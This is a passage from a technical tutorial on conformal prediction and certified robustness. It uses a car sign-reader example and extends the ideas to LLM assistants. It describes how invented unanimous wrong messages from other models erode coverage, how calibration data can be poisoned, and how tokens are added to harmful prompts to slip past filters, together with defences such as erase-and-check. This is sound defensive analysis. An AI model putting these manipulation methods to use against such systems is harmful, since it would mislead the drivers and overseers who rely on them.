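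The carmaker usually can't calculate the bound, because it doesn't know the distance to data it hasn't seen yet. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only if the user has some reason to expect a small loss. If an attacker always submits one chosen photograph, the distance is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Coverage over a ball of distributions

The carmaker can also choose a limit on the shift and demand 90% coverage for every source within it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do this with an *f-divergence*, which measures how far the likelihood ratio between two distributions is from 1:

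$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = E_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the calibration source, $Q$ is the new one, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The ball contains every $Q$ for which the divergence is at most $\rho$. Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst case depends on the scores only through the coverage $\beta$ that a threshold has on the calibration source. For $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the lowest coverage anywhere in the ball is

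$$g(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

or zero if this is negative. The carmaker therefore chooses $\beta$ so that $g(\beta) = 0.9$. With $\rho = 0.02$, $\beta$ is about 0.945, and the 946th smallest score is high enough.

A radius of 0.02 allows the share of night-time photographs to rise from 10% to 16%. A rise to 50% requires a radius of about 0.89, which raises the threshold to the 995th smallest score. The carmaker needs such a high threshold because the ball also contains every other shift of that size, including changes in how labels relate to images. If the carmaker knows that only the share of night driving has changed, it can reweight instead.

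The guarantee depends on choosing a large enough radius. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate plausible future shifts, but they describe it as heuristic. They also cite evidence that some shift is hard to avoid. When other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection process, the accuracy of published models fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

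An f-divergence ball of this kind excludes any source that can produce inputs the old one never could. That rules out the first snow, and it may rule out a source in which every photograph differs from an old one by a single colour step. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball that allows both:

$$\inf_{\gamma}\; P_\gamma\big(\|Z - Z'\| > \varepsilon\big) \le \rho$$

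Here $\gamma$ is a way of pairing data points $Z$ from the old source with points $Z'$ from the new one. A new source is in the ball if, under some pairing, at most a share $\rho$ of the pairs are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the ball contains exactly the sources that can be produced by moving every data point from the old source by at most $\varepsilon$ and then replacing a share $\rho$ of the points with anything.

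According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), the user can adjust the threshold for the two changes by raising the coverage level by $\rho$ and adding the largest change in score that a movement of $\varepsilon$ can cause. Take $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.14$, and suppose labels stay the same when photographs move. With the Lipschitz network described earlier, a movement of 0.14 changes a score by at most 0.07. The carmaker takes the 920th smallest score, which gives 92% coverage on the old source, and adds 0.07 to keep that coverage when the photographs move by up to 0.14. Replacing 2% of the data can then lower coverage by at most 2 points, to 90%.

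If $\rho$ is zero, this is the loosened threshold that protected against tampering in the section on attacks. A ball around each input limits how far every photograph can move, but all of them may move. A ball of distributions can limit how many photographs change without limiting how far. The three kinds of ball therefore allow different changes:

| Change in the data | Ball around each input | f-divergence ball | Lévy–Prokhorov ball |
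|---|---|---|---|
| Every photograph changes very slightly | Allowed | Often excluded | Allowed |
| Night-time photographs rise from 10% to 16% | Excluded | Allowed if $\rho \ge 0.02$ | Allowed if $\rho \ge 0.06$ |
| Snow appears for the first time, in 1% of photographs | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed if $\rho \ge 0.01$ |

Suppose vandals put large stickers on the signs in 1% of the photographs. The altered images are far outside any useful norm ball, but the distribution of photographs has moved by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, so overall coverage falls by at most one percentage point. The prediction sets could still miss the correct label on every sign with a sticker. A guarantee over a ball of distributions averages over photographs, so it limits the fleet's overall miss rate but gives no assurance to a driver who encounters a sticker.

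One can also convert a limit on how much an attacker can change each input into an f-divergence limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who developed CAS, warn that this can make prediction sets needlessly large, because the f-divergence limit also allows many shifts that the attacker cannot produce.

### Several named sources

A carmaker that sells in three countries may have calibration photographs from each but not know which country a particular car is in. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, compute a separate prediction set from each source's calibration data and return the union. If a new photograph comes from the second country, that country's set contains the true label with probability at least 0.9, and so does the union. The guarantee also holds for any mixture of the three, because the union's coverage on a mixture is a weighted average of its coverages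 in the individual countries, which are all at least 0.9.

If all three countries use the same score, the union is the set with the highest threshold. With thresholds of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.88, the car uses 0.88 everywhere, and coverage in the easier countries rises above 90%. Using a different score for each country can make the union much larger, because the sets may contain different labels.

Yang and Jin therefore derive a common score that keeps the union small. It is a weighted sum of the label probabilities under the different sources, with more weight on the sources that are hardest to cover for the given input. In their tests on satellite images and medical data, this score kept coverage at the target for every source and gave much smaller sets than the union built from ordinary source-specific scores.

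Unlike group-wise calibration, the method works without identifying which group the car's photograph belongs to. It needs labelled data from every source on the list, and its guarantee doesn't cover a fourth country whose signs differ from those in the other three.

### Sequences without a distribution

Online methods can do without any assumption about where the data come from if the true label becomes known after each prediction. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, raises or lowers the threshold according to whether the last prediction set missed. At step $t$, the method aims for a miss rate of $\alpha_t$ instead of the fixed $\alpha$. Once the label arrives, it records $\text{err}_t = 1$ for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates the rate:

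$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the method reacts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the scores and calibration data stay the same, lowering $\alpha_t$ makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged.

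The proof first shows that $\alpha_t$ cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method returns all 40 labels, cannot miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, which counts as a miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}$$

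and, since $\alpha_{T+1}$ stays within those limits,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If the carmaker starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and runs the method for 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is $0.905/50$, or about 0.018. The long-run miss rate is therefore between about 8.2% and 11.8%. The exact equation gives a much tighter upper limit. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ is at least $-0.005$, the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most $0.105/50$, or 0.21 percentage points, which means at most 1,021 misses in 10,000 photographs.

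These limits hold for every possible sequence, even one from an opponent who knows the algorithm and chooses each photograph after seeing all the previous prediction sets. Researchers call such sequences "adversarial", but the word means something different in certified robustness, where the opponent must stay inside a perturbation ball. The method must, however, receive the correct label after each step, and a car at a junction usually doesn't. The method would suit a central service where people check the signs shortly afterwards.

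The bound holds only on average over the stream, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage. It guarantees nothing about the next photograph. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, an opponent may be able to cause 23 misses in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the method returns every label. The misses could also all be on stop signs, as long as there are enough hits on other photographs to compensate.

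The uninformative procedure described earlier also meets the long-run target. It returns all 40 labels with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. Over 10,000 steps, its miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so the rate will almost certainly be within 1.8 points of 10%.

Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They reported that it performed well on all 12, while a fixed miss rate clearly failed on four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also found that a larger step size makes the method adapt faster and tightens the long-run bound, but can make the sets swing between very large and very small.

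### Poisoned calibration data

Under the threat model so far, the adversary cannot alter the 999 calibration photographs. In calibration poisoning, the adversary does alter them, which can cause misses on unaltered photographs that reach the car later.

Suppose the attacker replaces 20 calibration photographs that score above the threshold with 20 very easy ones that score close to zero. These take the lowest places, so the 900th smallest score is now the one that was 880th in the clean set. By the rank argument, a clean new photograph scores at or below it with probability $880/1000$, so coverage falls to 88%.

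The carmaker can repair this by using the 920th smallest score as the threshold. At least 920 scores in the poisoned set are at or below it, and at most 20 of them are fake, so at least 900 are clean. The threshold is therefore no lower than the 900th smallest score in the clean set, and coverage is at least 90%. If nobody has tampered with the data, coverage is 92%. An attacker could make the sets larger by replacing easy photographs with hard ones, which could raise the threshold as high as the 940th smallest score in the clean set.

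Protecting against $m$ replaced photographs requires using rank $900 + m$. With 999 photographs, this works for up to 99 replacements. With more, the method has to return every label. The carmaker has to choose $m$, because it can't tell from the poisoned scores how many are fake.

#### Certifying the threshold

The rank rule assumes that a replaced photograph can have any score. Zargarbashi and colleagues get tighter thresholds by assuming limits on what the attacker can do. In one threat model, the attacker changes the labels of up to $k$ calibration images. In another, the attacker alters the pixels of up to $k$ images within a perturbation ball. The method searches over all the clean data sets that could have produced the observed one and uses the threshold that gives the largest prediction sets. Standard software solves this optimization problem in a few minutes.

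Their results for changed labels on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with a target of 90%:

| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, certified threshold | Average set size, certified threshold and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The certified threshold restored the target coverage with slightly larger prediction sets. With the ordinary threshold, however, coverage fell by a surprisingly large amount. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. With 100 images, one changed label can move the threshold by at most one rank, which lowers coverage by about one percentage point. The larger drop may come from a smaller calibration set in this experiment or from how the program computed the threshold.

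The limits matter most when the attacker can alter the pixels of every calibration image. The rank rule would then have to include every label, but the certified method can include fewer because each alteration is small. At $\ell_2$ radius 0.12, the average set had 1.84 of the 10 labels when the attacker could alter three images, and 3.17 when the attacker could alter all of them. At radius 0.25, the average when the attacker could alter every image rose to 7.32. Combining the method with CAS also protects against tampering with the new photograph.

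#### Certifying each prediction set

Even when average coverage is restored, poisoning may still have changed the prediction set for a particular photograph. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) give a pointwise guarantee against such changes. They call a prediction set *coverage reliable* if no permitted poisoning could remove a label from it, and *size reliable* if none could add one.

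Their method divides the calibration data into separate parts and computes a threshold from each. It assigns an image to a part by the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. The car then returns the labels that appear in enough of the resulting prediction sets. With 22 parts and $\alpha = 0.1$, a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all 22 is therefore still returned if four parts are poisoned, but might not be if five are.

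In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and 22 parts, Scholten and Günnemann certified for over 93% of prediction sets that four changes to the calibration data could not remove a label. For over 87%, they certified that 15 changes could not add one. A change means adding, deleting or relabeling an image. Replacing an image counts as two changes, so the first certificate covers only two replacements. Average coverage was 90.2%, and the sets contained 0.94 labels on average.

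The method is also meant to keep 90% coverage on clean data, but the argument for this appears to have a gap. The method sets the required number of votes as if the 22 sets were right or wrong independently, although they all use the same score for the same photograph. The true label gets 18 votes only if its score is no higher than the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. With 99 calibration images in each part and no tied scores, this gives coverage of about 89%. This small shortfall did not appear in the experiment, where the parts were smaller and rounding raised each threshold.

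Scholten and Günnemann also consider poisoned training data. Ordinary coverage still holds if the calibration photographs remain exchangeable with the new one, though the attacker can make the network worse and the prediction sets larger. An attacker who knows the calibration photographs can also lower coverage by poisoning the training data so that the network performs unusually well on them.

To limit the influence of any one training image, Scholten and Günnemann train 100 networks on separate parts of the training data and base the score on the networks' votes. The certificates are much weaker than those against calibration poisoning. With four changes to the training data, the method certified just over 34% of sets against the removal of a label, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels. With three changes to the training data and three to the calibration data, it certified just over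 31%. Each network is trained on only a hundredth of the training images, and they say the resulting loss of accuracy is an open problem on larger datasets.

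## Both guarantees applied to language models

Suppose the carmaker adds a voice assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers drivers' questions, sometimes after retrieving passages from manuals and websites or reading other models' answers. Before the carmaker can state either guarantee for it, it has to decide what counts as honest data and what the perturbation ball contains:

| Part of the input | Honest data | A possible perturbation ball |
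|---|---|---|
| The driver's prompt | Questions that drivers ask for their own reasons | All prompts within a few edits of the original |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from sources that no attacker has written or selected | All collections with at most a few documents replaced |
| Other models' messages | Messages from models that nobody has manipulated | All conversations with at most a few messages replaced |

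Coverage depends on all three parts together. If the carmaker calibrates on questions paired with its own manuals and later lets the assistant search the web, the inputs come from a new source, even if drivers ask the same questions.

### Removing claims until the rest are true

A question has far too many possible answers for the assistant to list and score, unlike a sign with its 40 possible labels. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) therefore shorten the answer instead of returning a set, a method they call *conformal factuality*. Removing a claim has the same effect as adding labels to a prediction set, because an answer that claims less is compatible with more possible facts.

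A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring function rates how likely each one is to be true. Here is a made-up answer about an amber tyre light:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The light means that tyre pressure is low | 0.95 | Yes |
| The driver should check all four tyres | 0.80 | Yes |
| The light always goes out after ten minutes | 0.60 | No |
| Cold weather can trigger the light | 0.30 | Yes |

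The method keeps the claims that score above a threshold. For this answer, any threshold of 0.60 or more removes the false claim, so its lowest safe threshold is 0.60, the highest score of any false claim. The carmaker would have people check the claims in the answers to 999 calibration questions, find the lowest safe threshold for each answer, and use the 900th smallest. By the rank argument, that threshold is also safe for a new question with probability at least 0.9:

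$$P(\text{every claim that remains in the answer is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the chosen threshold is 0.70, the tyre answer keeps its first two claims and loses the true claim about cold weather. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the claims that remain. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, while an answer with nine true claims and one false claim counts as a failure. As with ordinary coverage, the probability is an average over questions and calibration sets.

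A claim is "true" if it follows from some reference. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google to check them, and accepted subjective statements as well as factual ones. GPT-4 answered 50 prompts from each of three collections, which contain requests for short biographies, questions typed into a search engine, and mathematics problems. The best scoring function they could use in practice had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many contained the claim.

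On the biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. It raised that share by about 15 percentage points on the search questions by removing a quarter of the claims, and by about as much on the mathematics problems by removing a tenth. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each collection into 25 calibration and 25 test prompts, the measured share varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, roughly what such small samples would produce.

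The last step joins the remaining claims into readable text. The simplest form of the proof assumes that this step neither adds nor removes claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that such rewriting can bring fabricated claims back. Its method calibrates the distribution from which the model samples answers, rather than filtering the answers afterwards. The carmaker could also skip the rewriting and show the driver the list of remaining claims.

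Filtering works less well for mathematical reasoning, because each step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes the original score as independent, since it checks each claim only against the true facts. The filter can therefore remove the second step of a proof and keep the third.

### Which prompts the calibration data represent

The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on biographies does not extend to questions about other subjects, such as tyre pressure. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from supplied reference text, the calibration data must also represent the documents that the model will receive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal factuality in this setting in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. They used the same three kinds of task as Mohri and Hashimoto and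 assumed that the retriever always finds text sufficient to answer the question. They used a small language model to judge whether the claims were true, after comparing its labels with human ones.

Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did not hold when the data shifted or the input contained distracting material. They concluded that calibration data must closely match deployment data, as the theory requires.

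Chen and colleagues also found many empty answers when they set a high target for factuality. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. If 90 of 100 answers count as factual but 30 of those are empty, only 60 of the 70 non-empty answers, or about 86%, are free of false claims. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the factuality of those answers separately. A small model that checks whether the reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as a large language model, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

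Conformal methods can also put an interval around a rating that a language model gives to a text. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026), several language models rate the same text, for example from 1 to 5. Each rating gets its own conformal interval, and the method takes a weighted average of the endpoints. Averaging does not preserve coverage, so the method uses a further calibration set to determine how much to widen the result. The final interval is meant to contain the average rating from human judges. The calibration data are summaries of articles and dialogues, plus answers to reasoning problems, so the guarantee covers texts from these sources. It does not extend to texts from a system trained to get high ratings from these models, because that training changes the distribution of texts being rated.

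The reasoning datasets have about 200 examples each, and Liu uses a tenth of each dataset, about 20 examples, for the final widening. Liu's proof uses the standard rule for the threshold, but the method as described uses the plain 90% quantile, which gives only about 86% coverage with 20 examples.

### When other models agree on a wrong answer

In some systems, several language models read one another's answers before settling on one. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested coverage in this setting with four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The nonconformity score was again one minus the probability of an answer.

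Hu and Su calibrated on the answers that each model gave alone. They then presented the same questions with six short invented messages from other "models". Averaged over three runs with different messages, coverage was as follows:

| Invented messages | Coverage, target 90% | Coverage, target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All give the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
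| All give the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Only unanimous wrong messages reduced coverage. Giving one of the six speakers an official-sounding role made little difference. In a larger test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell further, to 69.8%. Coverage did not fall at a 99% target, but the sets contained nearly every answer.

#### The questions just inside the threshold

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as a single system. Unanimous wrong messages lowered this system's overall coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%. The *targeted band* is the tenth of questions on which the correct answer had only just qualified for the prediction set when the models answered alone. Coverage on this band fell from 87.3% to 47.4%.

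The size of that drop is uncertain. The main run had 300 questions, so each test half contained only about 15 from the band, and coverage there under pressure had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across random splits. The direction is much clearer, since coverage in the band fell for each of the four models, by 10 to 51 points.

An attacker does not need to know the correct answers to find vulnerable questions. Hu and Su simulated attackers who did not know the answers and each chose 10% of the questions to attack. Coverage on the chosen questions fell by 36 to 40 points, compared with 14 points when the questions were chosen at random. In one test, coverage fell from 92.2% to 51.9% on the chosen questions but only from 90.1% to 86.0% overall. A carmaker that monitored only overall coverage could easily miss such an attack.

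#### Counting the scores that cross

Let $s_0$ be the correct answer's score when the model answers alone, $s_1$ its score after the messages, and $\hat q$ the threshold. The loss of coverage is

$$P(s_0 \le \hat q < s_1) - P(s_1 \le \hat q < s_0)$$

The first term counts correct answers that the messages remove from the set, and the second counts those they add. In the main run, unanimous wrong messages removed 19.8% and added 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points.

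This equation holds for any change in scores, so it does not explain why the messages change the models' answers. It does show why a model's confidence when answering alone poorly predicts its coverage under pressure. When answering alone, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave the correct answer almost the same average probability, about 0.76. Under pressure, that probability fell by 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each model, Qwen's coverage fell to 61%, while Gemma's stayed at 90%.

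These shifts are also too large for the repair used for images, which adds the largest possible change in score to the threshold. Adding 0.75 to the thresholds in this study would put all four answers in every set.

#### Acting only on single-answer sets

A system can use the size of its prediction set to decide when to abstain. Hu and Su tested a rule that Wang and others proposed in 2026 for groups of language models. Under this rule, the system acts on its own if the set contains one answer and asks a person if the set contains more than one.

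Under pressure, the averaged system's top answer often changed from correct to wrong. In 12.1% of these cases, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it without human review. For single models, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Gemma-2-9B to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and was 71.4% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

For the averaged system, the rule still stopped most of the attacks, but the system acted far less often, on 9.2% of questions under pressure compared with 44.6% without it. In a typical test half of 150 questions, that is about 14 actions. The top answer changed from correct to wrong on about 64 questions, and the system still acted on 12.1% of those, or about 8. More than half of its actions were therefore wrong. A person relying on such a system would care more about this rate than about the 12.1%.

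#### Why the usual corrections fail

Reweighting for covariate shift has no effect, because the questions are the same in calibration and testing, so every weight is 1. The carmaker could count the messages as part of the input, but it would then need to know how likely each message is in deployment. An attacker can choose new messages after the carmaker has estimated these probabilities.

Calibrating each model separately corrects a different problem. With one shared threshold, Llama seemed almost immune to pressure, with 99.3% coverage, because the other models gave some correct answers very low scores, which made the threshold lenient. With its own threshold, Llama's coverage fell to about 72%. Mistral's reached about 74%, so three of the four models still missed the 90% target. At a 95% target, separate thresholds raised Qwen's coverage to about 90% and Mistral's to about 88%, much closer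 to the target but still below it.

Raising the averaged system's coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced the rate of acting on wrong answers from 12.1% to 1.9%. But coverage on the targeted band was still 21 points below the new target, and under pressure the system acted on its own for only 2.6% of questions. Adaptive prediction sets, whose score adds up probabilities, seemed to resist the attack only because nearly every set contained all four answers.

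Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored overall coverage to 90.0% and raised the targeted band to 83.9%. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answers, and the system acted on its own for only 3.6% of questions. Hu and Su object that a defender who could label the attacked questions in advance could discard them. That objection applies to using a separate threshold for attacked questions. The carmaker could use the threshold calibrated under pressure for every question without any labels, but its guarantee would cover only messages like those used for calibration.

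The carmaker can keep the original guarantee more simply by building the prediction set from the answer the model gives alone, before it reads any messages. Other models' messages then can't change the set, but the system loses any benefit the discussion might have brought. If the messages have to influence the answer, Hu and Su advise against letting the system act on single-answer sets without a person involved. They also suggest testing how often wrong messages change each candidate model's answers. In each of their two groups of tests, this measure ranked the six models fairly well by coverage under pressure, but six models are too few to set a safe limit.

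Hu and Su tested models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters and did not attack a complete deployed system, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. The loss of exchangeability doesn't depend on the model, because calibration on answers a model gives alone cannot guarantee coverage for answers influenced by outside messages.

### Certificates that count edits

Certificates for text usually count edits, because text has no natural equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of *tokens* (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) that turns one into the other. An edit ball of radius 2 around a text contains every text that an attacker can reach with at most two edits.

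Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a certificate of this kind called CERT-ED, which Huang and others published in 2024. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. It makes copies of the text, deletes each token from each copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often across the copies.

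If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. What remains is then the same as if the attacker had changed nothing. If a share $p$ of the clean text's copies vote for a label, the share $p'$ after the attack therefore satisfies

$$p' \ge p - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r)$$

This bound also holds for any other mix of $r$ edits. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the label keeps at least 85% of the vote after one edit and 54% after five. After six, the bound falls below one half and the certificate fails. A higher deletion rate allows more edits but leaves the classifier less text. At 90%, about five tokens of a 50-token text remain.

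Zargarbashi and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they had trained to sort news items from the AG-News collection into four topics. The test set had 7,600 items:

| Edits allowed | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 14.5% |

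Topic classification is a favourable case because the few words the noise leaves are often enough to reveal the topic of a news item. The answer to a question about whether it is safe to keep driving may depend on a single word, which the noise will usually delete.

They also calibrated their proxy certificate, the one-run test with a limit on average errors, for attacks that only insert tokens. With one insertion, 70.7% of texts passed, and with five, 4.5% did. The paper appears to have swapped its formulas for insertions and deletions. For example, a classifier might give the correct label to every copy except those containing one particular word. The clean text lacks this word, so $p = 1$. After an attacker inserts the word, only the copies that lose it get the correct label, and their share is $p_{\text{del}}$. The paper's formula for insertions would leave the share at 1. The proxy's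 5% limit therefore seems to apply to deletions rather than insertions. The table above is unaffected because it uses the bound for all edits.

### Certified prompt filtering

A chatbot may use a separate filter to detect harmful requests, and an attacker may try to hide such a request by adding tokens to it. In 2023, Kumar and others proposed a certified defence called erase-and-check. It removes up to $d$ tokens from the prompt in every permitted way, then runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system refuses the request.

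If an attacker added at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the system refuses the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. Unlike smoothing, this guarantee doesn't depend on adding noise or taking a vote.

The certificate preserves the filter's decision on the original prompt, whether or not that decision is correct. If the filter detects 92% of harmful prompts in a sample without attacks, the system still refuses at least those prompts after the attack. Like certified accuracy, the 92% is an estimate for one source of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless prompts. The system may refuse these more often than the filter alone would, because the filter now has many chances to raise a false alarm on each prompt.

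The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If tokens can be added only at the end, allowing for 20 of them requires 21 checks. If tokens can be added anywhere, allowing for three in a prompt of 100 tokens requires 166,751 checks.

### Paraphrases and inserted documents

Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. A driver might ask "Is it safe to drive with the tyre light on?" or "Can I keep going while the tyre warning shows?" The questions mean nearly the same, but turning one into the other takes eight edits if every word is one token, which is outside the largest ball in the AG-News experiment. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning with one edit. A certificate covering that edit would require the assistant to give the same answer to both versions, even though the correct answer has changed.

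A retrieved document can add hundreds of tokens at once. Even if every noisy copy of the clean text votes for the same label, the bound for 300 edits is useful only if $p_{\text{del}}^{300}$ is above one half. The noise would have to delete about 99.8% of tokens, leaving less than one token of a 400-token prompt on average. The six invented messages in the peer-pressure study would also lie far outside a ball of five edits. Erase-and-check has the same limit because it cannot recover a prompt that an attacker has rewritten rather than extended.

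The carmaker can also use a ball that counts changed documents instead of changed tokens. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages, answers the question separately from each one, and returns the most common answer. If eight passages lead to "stop driving" and two to "carry on", replacing one passage can move at most one vote from the first answer to the second. After two replacements the vote is still at least six to four, but a third could make it five to five. The certificate therefore covers any change to up to two passages, however long or persuasive the new text is.

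This vote works only if each answer depends on a single passage, so the assistant cannot combine facts from several. It also requires a limit on how many of the ten passages an attacker can control. The same vote over other models' messages would not have helped in the peer-pressure study, where all six messages were false.

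## How to state which guarantee a system has

A deployer can write an accurate claim about any system by answering eight questions. A deployer who can't answer all eight should report a measurement instead of a guarantee.

1. What event does the claim cover? The claim should say whether the set contains the true label or the label stays the same, because words such as "reliable" fit both.
2. What does the probability range over? It may be the draw of the calibration set and the new photograph, the draw of the new photograph alone, or the noise that the car adds. Some certificates involve no probability.
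3. Is the guarantee marginal or pointwise? Zargarbashi and colleagues give this its own column in their main table of results, which marks randomized smoothing as pointwise and their proxy certificate as marginal.
4. Where and when did the clean data come from? The answer should include the countries, cameras and dates, who labelled the photographs, and what the staff threw away. If they discarded blurred photographs, the claim does not cover blurred photographs.
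5. What does the perturbation ball contain? A norm and a radius are not enough without the scale of the numbers. A radius of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 36 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the software divides every colour value by 0.25 before the network receives it, a radius of 0.14 measured after that step is only 0.035 in the original photograph.
6. What may the adversary know and touch? Zargarbashi and colleagues let the adversary know the network and the clean input, but not control the computation or know the noise, which the system draws afresh for every query. A coverage claim should add that the adversary may not choose the clean photograph.
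7. How large were the samples, and how often can the procedure fail? The claim should also state whether a failure probability applies to each photograph or to all of them together.
8. What ends the claim? A new network, camera or country can end it, and so can a date or a poor result in a regular check.

The seventh question matters more as the fleet grows. Suppose each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid. If the fleet certifies a million photographs, up to 1,000 certificates could be invalid on average. To keep the chance of even one invalid certificate below 1%, the carmaker could allow each a failure probability of one in 100 million. With 10,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, a label would then need only slightly more votes for a certificate at radius 0.14, about 6,380 instead of about 6,250.

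### Four complete statements

The carmaker could make the following statements, depending on its method. The dates and test results are invented. Distances are in the $\ell_2$ norm, with colour values from 0 to 1.

With conformal prediction only:

> For an unaltered photograph from the same source as our calibration photographs, the sign reader returns a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over draws of the 999 calibration photographs and the new one, and it may not hold for a particular photograph, kind of sign or time of day. About 2% of calibration sets of this size would give coverage below 88%. We drew the 999 at random from recordings that our test cars made in Germany between September 2025 and August 2026, and we did not train the network on them. On 1,000 further photographs from this source, the sets contained an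 average of 1.6 of the 40 labels. We make no claim about photographs that someone has altered or selected. The guarantee no longer applies if we change the network, the camera or the image processing, or if driving conditions differ from those in the recordings.

This does not exclude a case where malicious software slightly alters a photograph of a stop sign and the set then omits "stop".

With a certificate only:

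> When the car accepts a label, its smoothed classifier gives that label to every image within distance 0.14 of the photograph received. If an adversary moved the clean photograph by no more than 0.14, the change did not affect the label. The certificate does not cover larger changes. It holds for each photograph separately, whatever its source, except that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being invalid. That chance comes from the Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.5$, 10,000 copies) that the car draws afresh for each photograph. The adversary may know the network and choose the photograph, but may not predict the noise or alter the car's software. Without a certificate, the car rejects the label and alerts the driver. On 1,000 unaltered photographs that our test cars took in Germany between September 2025 and August 2026, the car accepted 640 labels, of which 512 were correct. These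 counts apply only to the current network.

The network can still misread a clean "limit 50" sign as "limit 80", and the car can accept the wrong label with a valid certificate. The test contained 128 such errors.

With robust coverage, based on a Lipschitz network:

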